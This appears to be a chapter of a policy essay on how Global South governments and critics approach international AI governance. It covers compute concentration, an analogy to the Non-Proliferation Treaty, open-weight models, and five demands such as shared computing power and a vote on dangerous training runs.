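In Geneva, the Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). They asked for permanent help building skills and institutions, including technology transfer, and for voluntary funds to pay for it. They also wanted the Dialogue to produce practical partnerships and wanted UN agencies to coordinate better. They supported human oversight and safeguards against bias, but did not mention annotators' wages, mining or a vote on dangerous AI.

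Uruguay's delegation read out that statement. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that the statement doesn't mention human rights, although Uruguay's own does. A bloc that includes both Uruguay and Iran can agree more easily on asking for computers than on human rights. The article also reports little in governments' statements about where they would deal with AI as a threat to peace or security, and identifies access to technology as the most promising common ground.

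The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, expressed the same priority in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that developing countries could become dependent on foreign AI trained on their own national data, and said that "a handful of large economies" cannot decide on AI governance alone.

BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, adopted a separate statement on AI at its summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. Its leaders wanted the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, each state to be free to make its own rules, and poorer countries to get access to the technology. They also asked for safeguards against unauthorised use of copyrighted work, including ways to pay its owners. This is close to what Couldry and Mejias want, though it would help publishers more than the people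 whose clicks and messages companies collect.

The African Union's strategy of July 2024 is mainly about using AI for development, but it also discusses job losses, disinformation and threats to Indigenous knowledge. At a meeting in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent.

China offers Southern governments another forum for AI governance. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and a year later Xi Jinping opened a governance meeting there. The president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). This gives poorer countries some bargaining power, but China also sells AI and has its own interest in which countries depend on it.

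These governments agree with decolonial critics that too few countries control AI, but they mostly want a larger share of the industry rather than to change what kind of industry it is. Their position resembles Arora's more than Couldry and Mejias's. A global limit on dangerous AI would probably require giving foreign inspectors access to data centres, which could be difficult because these governments also insist on national sovereignty.

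### Limits that could freeze the gap

People who want to prevent an AI catastrophe often propose that governments adopt limits such as capping sales of advanced chips, requiring permission for the largest training runs, and stopping companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models. Training runs are the long computations that produce a new model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model and alter it.

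Almost all of the computing power that such limits would cover is in two countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance and China 15%. The remaining 10% includes rich countries such as Germany, Japan and France, which now play marginal roles, according to Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*. The data cover only known systems, so secret ones could change the figures, especially for China.

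The largest system in the study, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips and cost about $7 billion, roughly half of what Rwanda's economy produces in a year. According to the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13.

The obvious comparison is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire one. In return, those members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have nuclear weapons. India never joined, and in 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

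The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably also made the world safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Historians disagree about how much of this is due to the treaty, but its unequal rules can still benefit countries without the bomb, which have good reason to want their neighbours to go without it too.

The comparison fails on where the danger comes from. The treaty was mainly meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Some AI dangers, such as attacks by criminals, would also grow if more groups had the technology, but the first company to build a superintelligence could lose control of it. A rule that let American and Chinese companies continue while everyone else stopped would be unfair, and it wouldn't prevent loss of control because it would exempt the companies most likely to cause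 it.

The effect on inequality depends on whom a limit covers. Suppose a country has 1% of the leader's computing power and both would otherwise double theirs every nine months, the rate at which the performance of AI supercomputers has grown. Three years allow four doublings, a factor of 16:

- **Only the follower stops growing:** its computing power falls from 1% to 1/16 of 1%, or about 0.06%, of the leader's.
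- **Only the leader stops growing:** the follower reaches 16% of the leader's level after three years and catches up after about five.

The United States came close to imposing the first kind of limit. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on chip exports that exempted 18 allies, none of them in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. It would have limited most other countries to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over three years, unless the country or the buyer qualified for an exception. xAI had about four times that many in a single system. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The rule was intended mainly to protect America's lead over China rather than to prevent extinction, but it shows how easily a limit on chips can favor some countries over others.

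A better nuclear model is a ban that applies to every country. Latin American countries agreed in 1967, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them in the Global South, voted for a treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons altogether. The ban on developing superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025 is closer to these agreements than to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its weakness is that the countries it most needs to bind can refuse to join, as every nuclear-armed country has done with the 2017 treaty.

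Limits on open weights are hard to make fair. A hospital in Accra that runs a downloaded model can keep patients' records on its own computers, and no foreign company can cut it off. A ban on open weights would take that away, while a company rich enough to train its own model would lose little. But anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its developer can't see or stop any misuse. The UN panel describes both the benefits and the risks, and worries about open models that become capable of attacking national infrastructure. Countries with weak cyber defences would then have the most to lose from open models, though they also have the most to gain from them. One compromise would be to keep only the most dangerous models closed and oblige their owners to give other countries reliable access.

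### Why poorer countries might want limits

Most Southern governments have good reason to support limits on the AI race, even on unequal terms. Kenya is not about to train a model that rivals those of American and Chinese companies, so permission to try is worth little to it. Whichever country wins, Kenya will probably have to buy from the winner. But if a company loses control of a powerful system, or criminals use one to design a virus, the consequences could reach Nairobi as easily as San Francisco.

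Two things weaken this argument. A limit could delay cheaper medicine or better teaching software, which people with few doctors and teachers need most. And "cannot win" describes only the present, so India or Brazil might reasonably refuse a permanent ban if new methods could one day make advanced AI affordable to them.

A treaty could deal with both by covering only the largest and most dangerous training runs, expiring unless governments renewed it, and guaranteeing access to useful systems. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that poorer countries should not rely on promises, since the five recognized nuclear powers got what they wanted immediately and other countries are still waiting for them to disarm. An AI treaty could instead let the limits on other countries lapse if the leading powers failed to provide the promised access or exceeded their own limits.

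### Five demands

Critics' proposals for global governance mostly fall into five groups. Several of these proposals would take little or nothing away from extinction prevention, whereas the planner in the earlier comparison of risks had to choose between programmes.

| Demand | Relation to preventing extinction | Adoption by governments |
|---|---|---|
| Labour standards in supply chains | Mostly independent, may help a little | General laws in France, Germany and the EU |
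| Rights over data and resources | Mostly independent | Partial, as in Brazil and Congo |
| Shared computing power | Helps or competes, depending on its use | National schemes, as in India; a UN fund proposed |
| A vote or veto on dangerous AI | Helps if voters are cautious | None by the United States or China |
| Digital non-alignment | Can help or compete | Partial, as in Brazil |

**Labour standards** would make AI companies answerable for how their contractors treat workers, as former moderators have sought in Kenya's courts. A 2017 French law already requires very large French companies to look for serious abuses among their subcontractors abroad and try to prevent them. The EU passed a similar directive in 2024 that also covers foreign companies with large European sales, but has since narrowed and delayed it. Neither was written for data work. In 2025 the members of the International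 Labour Organization agreed to aim for a binding convention on platform work, though it would bind only the countries that ratify it.

Treating data workers better might slightly improve safety, because workers who have time to think will make fewer mistakes. It would also cost too little to compete with safety research for funding, if OpenAI's contract with Sama is typical.

**Rights over data and resources** would let people refuse to supply AI companies or charge them for it. Congo's cobalt quotas are one example. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed that AI developers pay royalties for the copyrighted work they train on. Such charges might slow AI development slightly, but they would apply to harmless systems as much as dangerous ones, so they are a poor way to prevent extinction.

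It also matters who holds the rights. Png describes the Indigenous data sovereignty movement, which wants Indigenous peoples, not only states, to control data about their communities and lands. Te Hiku Media works this way, whereas Congo's quotas give power to the government.

**Shared computing power** is Southern governments' most frequent demand. India already rents more than 30,000 advanced chips to its researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI with a target of about $3 billion. That is less than half the cost of the system xAI had in March 2025, so the fund would not create another competitor in the race to superintelligence, but it could pay for smaller models in neglected languages and for testing foreign models before people rely on them. Kenya already belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes,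 but it can't do much testing without computing power.

Critics of the fund worry more about dependence. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that if technology companies contribute computing time, models and training, countries will get more access to AI without more control over it. A domestic data centre may still use Nvidia chips, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI's models. McNeil thinks the UN treats exclusion from the AI market as the problem, when it should also ask who controls that market. This is a fair criticism of donations in kind, but it applies less to a fund that gave countries cash and let them choose how to spend it.

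**A vote or veto on dangerous development** follows from Png's idea of co-governance. It would also help most to prevent extinction, because people who share the danger but not the profits have reason to be careful. Giving every country a veto would let any one government block everything, so a majority vote on training runs above an agreed size would be more workable. But governments might not vote cautiously. Many in the South want AI sooner, and a company could offer them cheap access in return for votes, as rich countries have sometimes offered aid.

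The larger obstacle is that the United States and China would have to accept the result. The United States objected even to a panel that can only write reports, and did not change its position after 117 countries voted in favour. The Group of 77 has not made the idea one of its main requests.

**Digital non-alignment** means refusing to depend on either American or Chinese technology. In The Ideas Letter, Slobodian traces the idea to the 1970s and 1980s, when Latin American and other Southern governments demanded a New International Economic Order. They also demanded a New International Information Order to reduce the North's control of cables, news services and television. Slobodian presents Brazil's legal action against Musk's platform X as a step towards non-alignment, along with the country's plans to keep data and data centres at home. Critics rarely call for digital nationalism, partly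 because the governments best known for closing off the internet did so to silence their opponents.

Non-alignment would conflict with efforts to prevent extinction if it led many countries to build powerful models of their own and refuse inspections. It could also help those efforts if non-aligned countries together pressed Washington and Beijing to limit their own AI companies. They would have minerals, sites for data centres and billions of customers to bargain with. Eight non-aligned countries, including Brazil, Ethiopia, India and Nigeria, applied similar pressure in the 1960s at the Geneva disarmament talks that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and helped get the promise of disarmament into the text.
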